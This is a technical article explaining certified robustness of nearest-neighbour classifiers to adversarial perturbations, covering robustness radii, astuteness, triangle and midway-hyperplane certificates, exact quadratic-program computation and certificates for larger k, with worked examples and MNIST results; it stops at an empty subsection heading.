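# Certified robustness of nearest-neighbour classifiers and how much training data it needs

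## What the nearest-neighbour rule does and what a robustness radius guarantees

A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the label of a new input from the labels of the stored examples closest to it. Fix and Hodges described the method in 1951, and it is still among the simplest in machine learning because training involves little more than storing the data. The training set holds n examples, each a list of d numbers with a known label. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of d = 784 brightness values. For a new input, the k-nearest-neighbour rule computes the distance to every training example, finds the k closest and returns the label that most of them have. The test data are further examples from the same source, kept out of the training set. The classifier's accuracy is the share of test examples it labels correctly.

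With k = 1, the rule gives an input the label of its closest training example. This divides the input space into Voronoi cells, each made up of the points closer to one training example than to any other. Moving an input changes its predicted label only when it crosses into a cell with a different label.

How close two points are depends on the distance used, and two distances are common in this field. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between coordinates. Maximum-coordinate distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate. The same change can be small in one and large in the other. Brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a change of 0.1 in maximum-coordinate distance and of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 in Euclidean distance. For data with d coordinates, a guarantee for Euclidean changes up to r covers maximum-coordinate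 changes only up to r/√d. A classifier may also use one distance to pick neighbours while its robustness is measured in another, so a robustness figure means little until both are known.

The data limit how accurate any classifier can be. With two labels, 0 and 1, the label probability η(x) is the probability that an input x has label 1. An input determines its label only if η(x) is 0 or 1. Elsewhere the classes overlap, and no classifier can always be right. The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts the more probable label for each input: 1 where η(x) is at least one half, and 0 elsewhere. No classifier is more accurate, but building it requires knowing η, which is unknown in practice. For classes that do not overlap, the useful quantity is the class separation s, the smallest distance between two possible inputs with different true labels.

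### The robustness radius

An adversarial example is a test input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gives it a different label. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes this as evasion, an attack on a model already in use. One of its examples is black and white stickers that make a classifier misread road signs. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, by Jia, Liu and colleagues, proves separate bounds for robustness to tampering with the training set. This is a different guarantee because it limits the number of altered training examples, not the distance a test input moves.

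Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, define the robustness radius ρ(f, x) of a classifier f at an input x as the shortest distance from x to an input that f labels differently. They assume an attacker who knows everything about the classifier, including the training data, but can alter only the test input. If the radius at x is 3, no change shorter than 3 alters the label, whatever method the attacker uses.

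Suppose k = 1 and there are two training points, (0, 0) with label 0 and (10, 0) with label 1. Their Voronoi cells meet along the line where the first coordinate equals 5. A test input at (2, 4) receives label 0, and its robustness radius is 3, the perpendicular distance to that line.

### Why the goal is astuteness

A large radius is easy to get. A classifier that gives every input the same label never changes its answer, so its radius is infinite everywhere. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri point out that a demand for some minimum radius at every possible input would in fact admit only this constant classifier, since any other has a boundary somewhere and inputs right beside it. They therefore ask for robustness only at inputs that the data distribution actually produces, and they ask for correctness as well. The astuteness of a classifier at radius r is the share of inputs from the data distribution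 that it labels correctly and at which its robustness radius is at least r:

Ast(f, r) = Pr( f(x) = y and ρ(f, x) ≥ r ),

where y is the true label of x. At r = 0 this is ordinary accuracy, and it can only fall as r grows. Some later work calls the same quantity robust accuracy.

The most accurate classifier can do very poorly by this measure. In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) place inputs evenly on the interval from 0 to 1 and let the label probability vary around one half in a sine wave with period r/2. (The printed wave takes values outside the range 0 to 1, so its height is halved here, which does not affect the argument.) The Bayes-optimal classifier follows the wave and is right about 82 per cent of the time. But every input is within distance r of inputs that the classifier labels differently, so its astuteness at r is zero. A classifier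 that always predicts the same label is right half the time and never changes its answer, so its astuteness is one half. When the goal is astuteness at r, the classifier to aim for is therefore the one with the greatest astuteness at r, which may differ from the Bayes-optimal one. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) characterises this classifier. The regions where it is robust at r for different labels must lie at least 2r apart, and within that constraint it maximises the probability that an input falls in one of these regions and has that region's label.

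### Certificates, sample guarantees and attack tests

Three kinds of evidence go under the name of robustness, and they are easy to confuse.

A certificate, or certified radius, is a proven lower bound on the robustness radius of one trained classifier at one input. For the one-neighbour rule, a simple certificate can be computed from h, the distance from the input x to the nearest training point with the predicted label, and m, the distance from x to the nearest training point with any other label. Moving the input by t changes its distance to any fixed training point by at most t (the distance is 1-Lipschitz), so h grows to at most h + t and m shrinks to no less than m − t. The label therefore stays the same as long as 2t < m − h, which makes (m − h)/2 a certificate. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) proves a version of this for learned distances, with an extra factor for how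 fast those distances can change. In the example above, h is 4.47 and m is 8.94, so the certificate is 2.24. This is smaller than the true radius of 3, and better methods close the gap.

That argument holds for any training set size n, including the two points in the example. A small or badly placed training set can still make certificates tiny, because (m − h)/2 is close to zero when a training point with another label lies almost as close to x as the nearest one with the predicted label. Results for a whole classifier are usually reported as certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it labels correctly and with a certificate of at least r. This is a lower bound on the share of test inputs at which the classifier is both right and robust.

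As Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position*, a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input of a different predicted class, and an input that an attacker has already altered can have one too. In that case the guarantee applies to the wrong label, so a certificate does not establish that the label is right. This is not a problem on test data with known labels, because certified robust accuracy counts only correct predictions. In deployment the true label is unknown, so a user cannot tell whether the certificate for a single input applies to a correct prediction.

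A sample guarantee is a theorem, proved before any data are seen, that n training points will probably give a radius of at least r on most inputs. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove a guarantee of this form for a one-neighbour rule that runs on a pruned training set. With probability at least 1 − 2δ over the random draw of the training data, the rule has a robustness radius of at least r − 2τ throughout a certain region, where τ is a small margin the user chooses. Roughly, an input x belongs to this region if two conditions hold. The label probability must stay clear of one half, on the same side, everywhere within r + τ of x and a little beyond. The ball of radius τ around x must also have probability at least 2C₀(d log n + log(1/δ))/n. The second condition determines how much data is needed, because it relaxes as n grows and tightens as d grows.

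The theorem does not specify the constant C₀, and the region depends on a distribution that the user does not know. The theorem therefore shows how the number of examples needed scales, but not what that number is. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's results give even less information about sample size. They call a learning method r-consistent if, for any tolerance, its astuteness at a radius slightly below r comes within that tolerance of the best possible whenever the number of examples n is large enough. The definition does not specify how large n must be.

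The covering distance a, which is the distance from a test input to the nearest training point of its own class, links sample guarantees to certificates. Adding training data reduces a, while training points of other classes always stay at least the class separation s away from the input. For a one-neighbour rule, a sample guarantee is therefore a claim that a will probably be small compared with s, which does not guarantee anything about a particular input. A certificate is computed from the actual distances to the current training points, so it gives no assurance about the radius after more examples are added.

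Robustness certificates and sample guarantees may both involve probabilities. *Robust Privacy* (2026) explains that some certificates are deterministic, while those from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, hold up to a failure probability that the user chooses. That probability concerns the random noise used in certifying, whereas the δ in a sample guarantee concerns the random sampling of the training data. The nearest-neighbour certificate above involves neither probability.

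An attack test is the weakest of the three. The tester runs one or more known attacks and records how often, or at what distance, they succeed. A successful attack of length t proves that the radius is at most t, but failed attacks give no lower bound on the radius, because a better attack may exist. In the two-point example, an obvious attack moves the input straight towards the training point with the other label and crosses the boundary after a distance of 3.35, although a distance of 3 in another direction is enough.

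The same error appears on real data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) computed the exact radius of a one-neighbour rule at 100 correctly classified images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The mean was 1.491 in Euclidean distance, and their quick certificate averaged 1.370. The earlier attacks they tried needed changes averaging from 1.616 to 4.561, depending on the attack, so a tester who relied on the weakest would have put the mean radius at about three times its true value. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, state the general relation for the share of inputs on which a classifier is robust: attacks overestimate it and certified robust accuracy underestimates it. The true share lies between the two estimates, and an exact method removes the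 gap between them. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that their one-neighbour rule classified 96.59 per cent of MNIST test images correctly, but only 72.94 per cent were both classified correctly and robust to changes of up to 0.1 in each coordinate. Attack and verification both gave this second figure.

Defences that relied on attack tests as evidence have a poor record. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that seven of nine defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018 only hid the gradients that attackers follow, and that researchers broke all seven. Researchers later broke all thirteen defences examined in another evaluation. A similar mistake is easy to make with nearest-neighbour rules, because their output jumps from one label to another and has no useful gradient. The failure of a gradient-based attack is therefore not evidence that such a rule is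 robust.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri had no general way to certify a radius in 2018, so they tested with attacks. Their pruned rule did better than the standard one on a two-dimensional synthetic set with 2,000 training points and on a set of shellfish measurements with 500 points in seven dimensions. On two MNIST digits, with 2,000 images in 784 dimensions, it was slightly less accurate under small attacks and more accurate under large ones. They concluded that the method helps most when the training set is large relative to the dimension. That is plausible and agrees with their theory, but the accuracies they report under attack are upper limits. One of their attacks was the straight-line kind, which overshot the exact radius by about 24 per cent in the later MNIST measurements.

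### Three sources of fragility

If the radius is too small, the remedy depends on the cause. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri distinguish three causes, by analogy with how statisticians split prediction error into bias, variance and the effects of the algorithm.

Robustness depends first on the distribution of the data. Distributional robustness is the share of inputs with a robustness radius of at least r in the limit of unlimited training data. If classes overlap or nearly touch, more data cannot help. Researchers disagree about whether real data are like this. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between differently labelled images in four datasets, taking the largest difference in any coordinate. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the closest pair in the training data was 0.212 apart, whereas attacks in experiments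 typically change each coordinate by at most 0.031. They also prove that if classes are separated by s, there is always a classifier with astuteness 1 at radius s/2 (they write 2r for s). Zhang and Sun, however, estimate that no classifier can exceed 67.49 per cent certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the size of change they study, because some images could belong to either class.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. A dataset usually gives each image one label, so we cannot tell from the distances between images that a label was uncertain, and the smallest distance between classes in a finite sample can only overstate the true separation. Zhang and Sun have to estimate label probabilities that nobody observes. The measured gaps are good evidence that close pairs are rare, but weaker evidence that the classes never overlap.

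The second source of vulnerability is too little training data. The available data may be enough to reach high ordinary accuracy but not to find a robust classifier, even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of distributions that shows this. Each distribution has a classifier with 100 per cent robust accuracy, and a simple learner attains 100 per cent ordinary accuracy on all of them, yet learning a robust classifier takes more data. Nearest-neighbour classifiers have this problem when the covering distance is large. A test input far from all training points of its own class may still get the right label, but a small perturbation can be enough to change it.

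The third source is the algorithm, as a clear example from Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri shows. One class fills the interval from 0 to 0.25 and the other the interval from 0.5 to 1. A histogram classifier, which divides the line into cells and takes a vote in each, has an empty cell from 0.25 to 0.5 and assigns it by default to the second class. This puts the boundary at the edge of the first class, and astuteness at radius 0.1 stays at 0.8 however much training data there is. A one-neighbour rule trained on the same data puts the boundary near 0.375, midway between the classes, and its astuteness approaches 1.

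In practice, the sources are harder to separate than their definitions suggest, because distributional robustness is defined by the large-data limit of a particular training method. A nearest-neighbour rule with fixed k, for example, loses all robustness in that limit wherever the classes overlap, even at inputs where the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri conclude that the training algorithm is the main cause of fragility in methods of this family. Their theorems concern unlimited data, so they don't show how much of the fragility at a realistic n comes from the second source.

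## Computing a certified radius for one nearest neighbour

For a one-neighbour classifier with Euclidean distance, a computer can find the exact robustness radius at an input x within seconds, even with 60,000 training images. Two simple formulas give smaller certified radii with less computation. Below, u is a same-class point, meaning a training point with the label that the classifier predicts at x, and v is an other-class point, meaning a training point with any other label.

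### The triangle bound

The certificate that takes the least computation is (m − h)/2, from the previous section, where h is the distance from x to the nearest same-class point and m is the distance to the nearest other-class point. It holds because the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third (the triangle inequality), so moving x a distance t can reduce m − h by at most 2t.

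A plain search for the nearest neighbour computes all n distances anyway, so this certificate takes almost no computation beyond the prediction. *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) uses it to show that if the classes lie s apart, every training point has a radius of at least s/2, because h is zero there. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) proves the bound for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so the bound also covers data that are not lists of numbers, such as strings compared by the number of edits between them.

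The triangle bound is weak because it assumes the worst possible arrangement, in which a single move takes x directly away from u and directly towards v. That happens only if x lies on the line between them. Suppose instead that x is (0, 0), the same-class point u is (10, 0) and the other-class point v is (10, 1). The label changes where the second coordinate passes 0.5, so the true radius is 0.5. Since h is 10 and m is about 10.05, the triangle bound is only about 0.025.

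### The midway-hyperplane bound

The points equally far from u and v form a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). An attacker who wants v to be the closer of the two has to move x across it. The distance from x to this midway hyperplane is

(‖x − v‖² − ‖x − u‖²) / (2‖v − u‖),

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. A negative value means that x is already closer to v, and it counts as zero.

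To make v closer than all same-class points, the attacker has to get past the midway hyperplane between v and each of them. The largest of these distances is therefore a lower bound on the cost of reaching v. The attacker can choose which v to aim for, so a certificate has to take the smallest such bound over all other-class points. Wang and colleagues published this formula in 2019:

certificate = min over v of [ max over u of the distance from x to the midway hyperplane of u and v ].

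The hyperplane bound is never worse than the triangle bound. For the nearest same-class point u at distance h from x and an other-class point v at distance m, the hyperplane distance equals (m − h)/2 multiplied by (m + h)/‖v − u‖. The path from v to u through x has length m + h, which is at least the direct distance ‖v − u‖, so the multiplier is at least 1. In the example above, the multiplier is 20.05, which raises the certificate from 0.025 to the true radius of 0.5.

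The full formula compares every same-class point with every other-class point, which for an MNIST image is roughly 6,000 times 54,000 pairs. A faster version compares each other-class point only with the nearest same-class point and needs about as many steps as the triangle bound. Voráček and Hein prove that its value always lies between the triangle bound and the full formula. The result stays valid because leaving out same-class points can only make the certificate smaller, but leaving out other-class points can make it too large.

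How much the midway-hyperplane bound improves on the triangle bound depends on the data. Voráček and Hein compared them on MNIST, using a classifier that stores 4,000 learned points instead of the training images. The exact radius averaged 1.99. The midway-hyperplane bound averaged 1.86, while the triangle bound averaged 0.39, about a fifth of the exact average.

### The exact radius as a set of quadratic programs

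The midway-hyperplane bound considers one hyperplane at a time, but the attacker has to satisfy all the conditions for a given v together. For each other-class point v, the exact method therefore solves this problem:

minimise ½‖x′ − x‖² subject to ‖x′ − v‖² ≤ ‖x′ − u‖² for every same-class point u.

Here x′ is the altered input. Both sides of each condition contain ‖x′‖², which cancels, so the conditions are linear in x′. The objective is a bowl-shaped quadratic, so the problem is a convex quadratic program, and every local minimum is also a global minimum. The smallest distance over all v is the robustness radius.

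The program only needs to compare v with training points of the predicted class. If a training point with any other label is even closer to x′ than v is, the attack still succeeds, because the nearest neighbour's label still differs from the predicted one. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* finds the same radius by computing the distance from x to every Voronoi cell with a different label. Each of its programs has up to n − 1 conditions, because a Voronoi cell can border the cells of training points from any class.

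For example, if the input is (0, 0), with a same-class point at (1, 0) and an other-class point at (0, 3), the distances are h = 1 and m = 3, and the triangle bound is 1. The midway-hyperplane bound is (9 − 1)/(2√10) = 1.265. This is also the exact radius, because with one same-class point the input has only one hyperplane to cross. The closest point on the boundary is (−0.4, 1.2), which is 1.844 from both training points.

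An attacker who moves the input straight towards (0, 3) reaches the boundary at (0, 1.333), which overstates the radius by 5 per cent. Wang and colleagues show that the shortest successful change does not always lie on a line from the input to a training point of another class, contrary to a claim by Sitawarin and Wagner, and that assuming it does can make the error in the radius arbitrarily large. With training points at (10, 0) and (10, 1), for example, the straight line crosses the boundary at a distance of 5.02, ten times the true radius of 0.5.

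Adding a second same-class point at (−1, 0) raises the exact radius to 1.333. The previous best attack, (−0.4, 1.2), is only 1.342 from the new point, so it keeps its label. An attack must now reach both midway hyperplanes, and the closest input that does so is (0, 1.333), where they meet. The midway-hyperplane bound stays at 1.265 because each hyperplane is that far away, and the triangle bound stays at 1. The straight-line attack is exact here, but the attacker can't tell that from the attack alone.

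Voráček and Hein give a test that can make the quadratic programs unnecessary. It takes the pair of points that determines the midway-hyperplane bound and finds the point on their hyperplane closest to x. If that point is at least as close to v as to every same-class point, the bound equals the exact radius. In the worked example, (−0.4, 1.2) passes the test with one same-class point but fails once (−1, 0) is present. For their MNIST classifier, the test gave the exact radius for 32.6 per cent of the correctly classified images, taking into account the limited range of pixel values.

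### Attacks from the program, certificates from its dual

Apart from ties, any x′ that satisfies all the conditions for one v is a successful attack, even if a closer one exists. Its distance from x is an upper bound on the radius. Certificates come from the dual problem, whose unknowns are weights on the conditions.

Fix v and write w = x′ − x for the change. The condition for a same-class point u becomes w·(v − u) ≥ c(u), where the dot stands for the sum of products of coordinates and c(u) = (‖x − v‖² − ‖x − u‖²)/2. Give each u a weight λ(u) that is zero or positive, and let g be the weighted sum of the vectors v − u. Adding up the weighted conditions shows that every successful change satisfies w·g ≥ Σ λ(u)c(u). Also, w·g is never more than ½‖w‖² + ½‖g‖², because ½‖w − g‖² cannot be negative. Putting the two together gives

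½‖w‖² ≥ Σ λ(u)c(u) − ½‖g‖².

The right-hand side, which we call D, does not contain w, so the inequality holds for every change that reaches v. For any weights that make D positive, the attacker needs a change of at least √(2D). The dual problem is to find the weights that maximize D, and at those weights the inequality becomes an equality.

In the example with two same-class points, c(u) is 4 for both, and the vectors v − u are (−1, 3) and (1, 3). Weights of 0.4 and 0 give D = 0.8 and a certificate of 1.265, the midway-hyperplane bound. In general, the dual gives that bound when only one weight is positive. Weights of 0.2 and 0.2 give 1.327, and the best weights, 2/9 each, give the exact value, 1.333.

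An attack needs a feasible x′ for only one v, but a certificate for the classifier needs weights for every v. The certificate's value is the smallest of the resulting bounds. A user can stop a dual solver early and still have a valid certificate, as long as every v has a bound.

### Screening and running time

An MNIST test image has about 54,000 other-class points, each requiring its own quadratic program. Wang and colleagues report that a commercial solver needed 20 seconds for one program with n = 6,000. Their algorithm avoids nearly all of this work.

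The algorithm handles the other-class points in order of distance from x and stores the length of the shortest attack found so far. Before solving the program for the next point v, it computes the distances from x to the hyperplanes midway between v and a few same-class points (eight in the MNIST runs). If any of these distances exceeds the length of the shortest attack, the algorithm skips v, because v cannot lower the minimum. In the worked example, it would skip an additional other-class point at (0, −5), because the hyperplane midway between that point and (1, 0) is 2.353 from the input and it has already found an attack of length 1.333.

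A second rule removes conditions inside a program. If x is already closer to v than to u, and the hyperplane midway between u and v is further from x than the attacker ever needs to go, the condition for u has no effect. The distance from x to v is a safe limit on how far the attacker needs to go, because moving x all the way to v always works. In the worked example, this limit is 3 for v = (0, 3). The hyperplane midway between v and a same-class point at (0, −10) is 3.5 from x, so the condition for that point can be dropped.

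With both rules and the sorting, an average of 2.53 programs per image remained, and an image took 8.3 seconds when the computer processed images one at a time. Without the sorting, 25.49 programs remained and the time rose to 36.7 seconds. In 100 sampled programs, the best solution had only about 50 positive weights out of some 7,600, so the solver, which starts with all weights at zero and adjusts one at a time, finishes quickly. On a tenth of the MNIST training data, it was more than 60 times faster than three standard solvers.

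These savings depend on the data, but the computation takes time polynomial in n and d even in the worst case. It solves fewer than n convex quadratic programs with fewer than n conditions each, and Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan proved in 1980 that such programs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The radius depends on the Voronoi diagram, but this method avoids computing the diagram, which would take time of order n log n + n^⌈d/2⌉. For images with 784 pixels, the exponent ⌈d/2⌉ is 392.

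Most of that computation goes into listing the corners and edges of the cells, which the quadratic programs don't require. A cube in d dimensions, for example, has 2^d corners, but a quadratic program needs only the 2d inequalities that describe it. For neural networks with ReLU units (which replace negative values by zero) and for ensembles of decision trees, the corresponding problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method is known and most computer scientists expect that none exists. When k is above 1, the number of programs grows steeply with k, and the next section gives certificates that avoid solving them.

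### The 2019 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested their methods on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. For each dataset they took 100 test images that the one-neighbour rule classified correctly, and they ran the methods on a server with one processor and one graphics card. The table gives the mean Euclidean length that each method found and the total time for the 100 images.

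| Method | Type of result | MNIST length | MNIST time (s) | Fashion-MNIST length | Fashion-MNIST time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway-hyperplane bound | certificate | 1.370 | 102 | 1.073 | 101 |
| All programs, with screening | exact radius | 1.491 | 178 | 1.128 | 131 |
| Programs for the 10 nearest other-class points | attack | 1.491 | 108 | 1.128 | 66 |
| Program for the nearest other-class point | attack | 1.530 | 44 | 1.142 | 38 |
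| Attack on a smoothed copy of the classifier | attack | 1.616 | 164 | 1.264 | 146 |
| Best of 10 straight lines | attack | 1.755 | 512 | 1.413 | 504 |
| One straight line | attack | 1.851 | 145 | 1.446 | 116 |
| Straight line to a class mean | attack | 4.561 | 41 | 4.179 | 39 |

The certificate was 8 per cent below the exact mean on MNIST and 5 per cent below it on Fashion-MNIST. It cut the running time by less than half, so there is little reason to use it instead of the exact computation for only a few hundred images. Solving the programs for just the ten nearest other-class points gave the exact mean to three decimals on both datasets. Those ten programs alone could not have confirmed that the mean was exact, because a more distant v can still have a closer boundary.

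Trying ten straight lines instead of one reduced the overstatement only from 24 to 18 per cent on MNIST and from 28 to 25 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. It also took at least about three times as long as the exact computation.

Voráček and Hein later computed the share of MNIST test images on which the one-neighbour rule is both correct and robust at a given radius, which a mean radius does not show. The rule's ordinary accuracy was 96.9 per cent. The robust share was 52.1 per cent at a Euclidean radius of 1.5 and 23.7 per cent at a radius of 2. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy was only 35.7 per cent, and the robust share at a radius of 0.25 was 25.7 per cent. Certified robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, so no certification method could raise the rule's robust share on CIFAR-10 above 35.7 per cent.

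Wang and colleagues also compared one nearest neighbour with a small neural network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1. Without an attack, the network was clearly better, with errors of 1.07 per cent on MNIST and 9.36 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, against 3.41 and 23.47 per cent for one nearest neighbour. Under attack, the network's errors rose to 81.68 and 81.85 per cent, and Wong and Kolter's verification method could not certify the network on any image. The exact robust errors of one nearest neighbour were 27.06 and 78.25 per cent.

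On MNIST this is a large lead, but the network was a weak baseline, since an attack error above 80 per cent at this size of change is typical without robustness training. Voráček and Hein cite a network trained for certified robustness that reaches 87.6 per cent certified robust accuracy on MNIST at the same size of change, compared with 72.94 per cent for one nearest neighbour. On Fashion-MNIST, one nearest neighbour led even the ordinary network by less than four percentage points when measured by attack. The authors themselves do not claim that one nearest neighbour is the better model, and they expect it to do badly on more complex images.

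### Other distances and limits on the input

A classifier can choose neighbours by Euclidean distance even when perturbations are measured in another way. This case is easy because only the objective changes, not the linear constraints. If perturbations are measured by the largest change in any coordinate, or by the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, each quadratic program becomes a linear program.

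If the attacker's limit applies to the largest coordinate change, Voráček and Hein replace ‖v − u‖ in the denominator of the closed formula with the sum of the absolute coordinate differences between v and u. If the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, they use the largest absolute coordinate difference instead. In the worked example with one same-class point, the formula gives 8/(2 × 4) = 1 under the first limit and 8/(2 × 3) ≈ 1.333 under the second.

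In high dimensions, computing the radius directly in the norm that limits the perturbation can certify many more images than converting a Euclidean certificate. To cover changes of up to 0.1 in each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels, a Euclidean radius would have to be at least 2.8. Only 23.7 per cent of the images have a Euclidean radius of 2 or more, so fewer than that reach 2.8. The linear programs certify 72.94 per cent of the images against the same changes.

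If the classifier chooses its neighbours by a different distance, the points equally far from u and v generally no longer form a hyperplane, and the conditions are not linear. The triangle bound still holds for changes measured in that distance, but computing the exact radius can become intractable. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, prove that deciding whether a point the classifier labels differently lies within a given distance is NP-complete when distance is the sum of absolute coordinate differences, and also when it is the number of differing entries in binary data.

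Voráček and Hein found one tractable exception, in which the classifier measures distance by summing the coordinate differences and the attacker's limit applies to the largest change in any coordinate. When the classifier measures distance by the largest coordinate difference, computing the exact radius is NP-hard for all three ways they measure the attacker's change.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so moderately sized problems may still be solvable. Using general-purpose solvers, Barceló and colleagues handled datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of points in under two minutes. In one black-and-white MNIST example, they found that the smallest change that would move the classification from 4 to 9 was flipping 13 of the 784 pixels.

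Restricting the attacker to valid inputs can increase the certified radius. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, but the programs above let an attacker use any number. In the example with one same-class point, suppose the coordinates cannot be negative. The closest attack, at (−0.4, 1.2), is then unavailable, and the radius rises from 1.265 to 1.333. The programs remain convex with these limits. Voráček and Hein found that such limits raised the average midway-hyperplane bound on their MNIST classifier from 1.86 to 1.96. The larger radius is valid only if the deployed system rejects or clips values outside the range.

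### How a certificate can be wrong

A certificate's reliability depends on the accuracy of the list of other-class points used to compute it. Large systems often use a search index to avoid computing all n distances. Hagai and Weiss, for example, used FAISS, which built an index for a two-class CIFAR-10 problem in 0.34 seconds and then took about 0.00001 seconds per prediction. Some indexes are faster because they return neighbours that are probably, but not certainly, the closest.

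If such an index misses the nearest same-class point, h is too large and the triangle bound is too small, but the certificate is still valid. If it misses the nearest other-class point, m is too large and the certified radius may exceed the true radius. The shortcut in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* can also overestimate the radius, because it examines only the cells of nearby other-class points, so it is an attack rather than a certificate.

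A certificate computed with exact distances does not cover a deployed classifier that uses approximate search. For some altered input inside the certified radius, approximate search may return a more distant neighbour, and the label can change even though the exact rule would have kept it. A user who needs the guarantee has to run exact search in deployment or extend the proof to cover the approximate index.

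Training sets sometimes contain the same example twice with different labels. If u and v coincide, there is no midway hyperplane between them, and the closed formula becomes zero divided by zero. A program can safely skip that pair and compare v with the remaining same-class points, but skipping v altogether would be unsafe because the classifier may give v's label to the whole cell that the two points share.

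Wang and colleagues exclude such duplicates when they prove that the best dual value equals the exact distance to v. The equality also holds without this assumption, because with linear constraints it requires only a feasible solution, and x′ = v is always one. But the result can be smaller than the true radius if the classifier breaks the tie in favour of u. If the nearest neighbour of x is such a duplicate, h equals m and every method returns zero.

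Ties also arise without duplicates, because an input exactly on the boundary is equally far from u and v. Barceló and colleagues give all ties to one of the two labels, so only that label's region includes the boundary. The label may flip exactly at the computed radius or only just beyond it, depending on the direction of the change. To be safe under any tie-breaking rule, a user should treat a certificate of r as covering only changes strictly shorter than r, and subtract a small margin for rounding errors in the computed distances.

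## Certifying larger k, prototypes and learned distances

With k = 1, one badly placed training point can change the label of the inputs around it. A vote among several neighbours reduces that risk but makes the exact robustness radius much harder to compute. Below, k is odd and q = (k + 1)/2 is the smallest number of votes that forms a majority. As before, u is a training point with the predicted label and v is one with any other label.

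### Why exact computation becomes hard

An order-k Voronoi cell is a region in which every location has the same k nearest training points. The votes, and therefore the label, are the same throughout a cell. The robustness radius is the distance from an input to the nearest cell with a different label. There can be as many cells as there are ways to choose k of the n training points. For n = 60,000, there are 60,000 such sets at k = 1, about 3.6 × 10¹³ at k = 3 and about 6.5 × 10²¹ at k = 5. Many of these sets have no cell, because no location has exactly those points as its k nearest. Even so, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, describe the number of cells as exponential in k and an exhaustive search as intractable for k above 1.

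Extending the one-neighbour method to larger k takes many more quadratic programs. With k = 3 and two labels, an attacker has to move the input until two of its three nearest neighbours are from the other class, while the third can be from the same class. An exact method therefore needs a separate program for every choice of two other-class points and one same-class point that is allowed to be closer than they are. With 6,000 training points per class, that makes about 1.1 × 10¹¹ programs, compared with 6,000 at k = 1.

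### A certificate for any k

In 2019, Wang and colleagues extended the midway-hyperplane bound to larger k without solving any optimization problems. Let H(u, v) be the distance from x to the hyperplane midway between u and v, or zero if x is already closer to v. Their argument has three steps.

1. To change the label, the attacker must bring at least q other-class points among the k nearest. This leaves room for at most q − 1 same-class points. Each of the q other-class points must therefore become at least as close as every same-class point outside some group of q − 1.
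2. For a given v, the attacker does best to exempt the q − 1 same-class points with the largest H(u, v). The change must still be at least as long as the q-th largest H(u, v), which we can write as R(v).
3. The attacker needs q such points v. Even with the cheapest choice, the change must be at least as long as the q-th smallest R(v).

The result is

certificate = q-th smallest over v of [ q-th largest over u of H(u, v) ].

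At k = 1 this is the midway-hyperplane bound. Whatever the value of k, it requires one distance for each pair (u, v), so the number of distances grows with n².

Suppose the input is (0, 0), the same-class points are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the other-class points are (0, 3) and (0, 4). With k = 1, the radius is still 1.333, as in the earlier example without the point at (0, 4). With k = 3, q is 2, and the second-largest H(u, v) is 1.265 for (0, 3) and 1.819 for (0, 4). The certificate is the second-smallest of these values, 1.819. This is also the exact radius, because a change of that length puts both other-class points among the three nearest.

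The certificate can also be far too small. Suppose the input is at 0 on a line, with same-class points at −1 and 1 and other-class points at −3 and 3. With k = 3, the formula gives a certificate of 1, but the true radius is infinite. Moving towards 3 means moving away from −3, so the two other-class points are never both among the three nearest, and the label never changes. The formula bounds the size of the change needed to reach each v separately and does not account for whether one change can reach q of them together.

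Wang and colleagues compared the certificate with an attack on 100 correctly classified MNIST images of the digits 0 and 8. The attack picks q nearby points from the other class, solves a quadratic program to make them the nearest, and then solves it again with q − 1 same-class points exempted. The table gives mean Euclidean lengths.

| k | Certificate | Attack | Attack ÷ certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
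| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 | 1.55 |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 | 1.66 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 | 1.73 |

The paper describes both bounds as tight, which is fair at k = 1 but hard to accept at k = 9, where the mean radius could be anywhere from 2.183 to 3.786. The longer attacks suggest that voting makes this classifier more robust, but the certified radii do not confirm it and even shrink slightly as k grows.

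With more than two labels, the formula still holds if all labels other than the predicted one count as a single class. It is then more pessimistic, because votes split among several other labels may not be enough to beat the predicted label.

### Searching outward through the cells

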